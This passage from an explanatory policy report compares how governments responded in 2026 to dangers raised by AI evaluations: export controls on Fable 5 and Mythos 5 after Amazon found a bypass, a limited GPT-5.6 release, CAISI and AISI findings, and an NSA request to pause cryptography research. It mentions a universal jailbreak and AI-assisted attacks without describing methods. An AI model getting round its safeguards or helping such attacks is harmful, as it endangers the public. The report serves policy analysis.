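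Burnham acted quickly, though he had no power over the developers. He had already spoken to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that Saturday, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he wants other countries to agree on human control of AI systems, openness about risks, benefits for the public and independent checks on developers. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on these at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. AISI is to propose technical standards much sooner, before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

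Burnham gave his advisers a fuller public answer than American officials gave in either of the June cases. But nothing he announced obliges a developer to do anything, and the international agreement is a year away. He might also have made similar announcements without the letter, because his government had an attack on one of its own departments to explain. He told the same committee that attackers had probably used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that more AI-assisted attacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

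### The request to pause cryptography research

While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both told the US government before telling the public. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked them to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

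No legal basis for the request is public. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. On 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption standards. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards, and both have brought forward their own move to them to the first half of 2027.

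The response was fast and included preparation as well as restriction. But it gives developers a reason to keep such discoveries secret, much as a binding test result would give them a reason to avoid testing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because others could make the same discoveries.

### Speed, consistency and explanation

| Case | Who raised the danger | Official response | Legal power | Visible result |
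|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon | Export controls | Export Control Reform Act, disputed | Both models offline; a new filter; Fable 5 back after 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, by showing officials the model | Request to limit the release | None invoked | 20 partners first; public release 13 days later |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Report to the developer | None needed | Flaws fixed within one business day |
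| DeepSeek | CAISI | Published evaluation and warning | None over the developer | No change by DeepSeek known to result |
| AISI's letter | AISI | Cabinet committee, calls, diplomacy | None over developers | No new obligation on them |
| Cryptography | OpenAI and Anthropic | Request to pause; advice to upgrade | None public | Access to findings restricted; earlier move to new standards |

Governments can act fast without a duty to do so. Lutnick imposed his controls about a day after Jassy called Bessent, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give a private verifier 72 hours just to refer an imminent danger to Lutnick. Undoing a mistake took longer because Anthropic had to satisfy several agencies that had no shared written standard.

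The government treated comparable models inconsistently. The best evidence is that officials left GPT-5.5 on the market while Anthropic and the security specialists said it could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. On 15 June, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Soon afterwards it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so its policy may have been becoming more consistent, but it still gave one company an order and the other a request.

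American officials explained their actions worst of all. The public learned the text of the 12 June letter from journalists, and the reasons for the GPT-5.6 request from a leaked memo and unnamed sources. Some secrecy was justified because a full account of a working bypass would help people use it, but that does not explain why officials could not say what level of risk prompted them to act or what would count as a fix.

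Outsiders cannot work out how often governments respond, because most findings are secret. Suppose that 20 of CAISI's evaluations revealed something serious and that outsiders know of three that led to a fix. The response rate would be 15% if the other 17 led to nothing, and 100% if they all led to undisclosed fixes. The known cases are not a fair sample either, since the press covers a ban on a famous model, but the public may never learn of a warning that everyone ignored. No one can tell whether any of these measures prevented an attack.

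### How each side reads these events

Supporters of a binding response see the June cases as the result of giving officials power without rules. One company lost its best models after a phone call, while its competitors kept selling comparable ones. A threshold written in advance would have applied to all of them. But a rule that depended on official evaluations would have missed the bypass Amazon found, even if it was as serious as officials believed, because the tests before launch had found no universal jailbreak and the government had apparently raised no objection. A good rule would need a way for outsiders to report a flaw and for official testers to check it within days.

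People who think evaluations should only inform can point to the ChatGPT Agent fix, which OpenAI made within a day even though CAISI had no power over it. The export controls deprived defenders of a useful tool and led to a filter against something weaker models could already do. The role of personal relations also fits Loesel's warning about political leverage. But the testing scheme was already voluntary and included no veto, and that did not protect Anthropic.

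Supporters of a duty to answer see the missing explanation as the worst failure. Under their approach, Lutnick would have had to state what Amazon had found, why it was more dangerous in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5, and what fix would be enough. Anthropic would have had to reply in writing. This might not have prevented the order, but it would have given Congress and other developers reasons they could check. Burnham's response to AISI suggests that a leader may answer promptly without being required to, and that an answer can leave developers free to carry on as before. In the cryptography case, officials could probably have given their reasons only to the congressional intelligence committees, since a public explanation might have helped attackers find the weaknesses.
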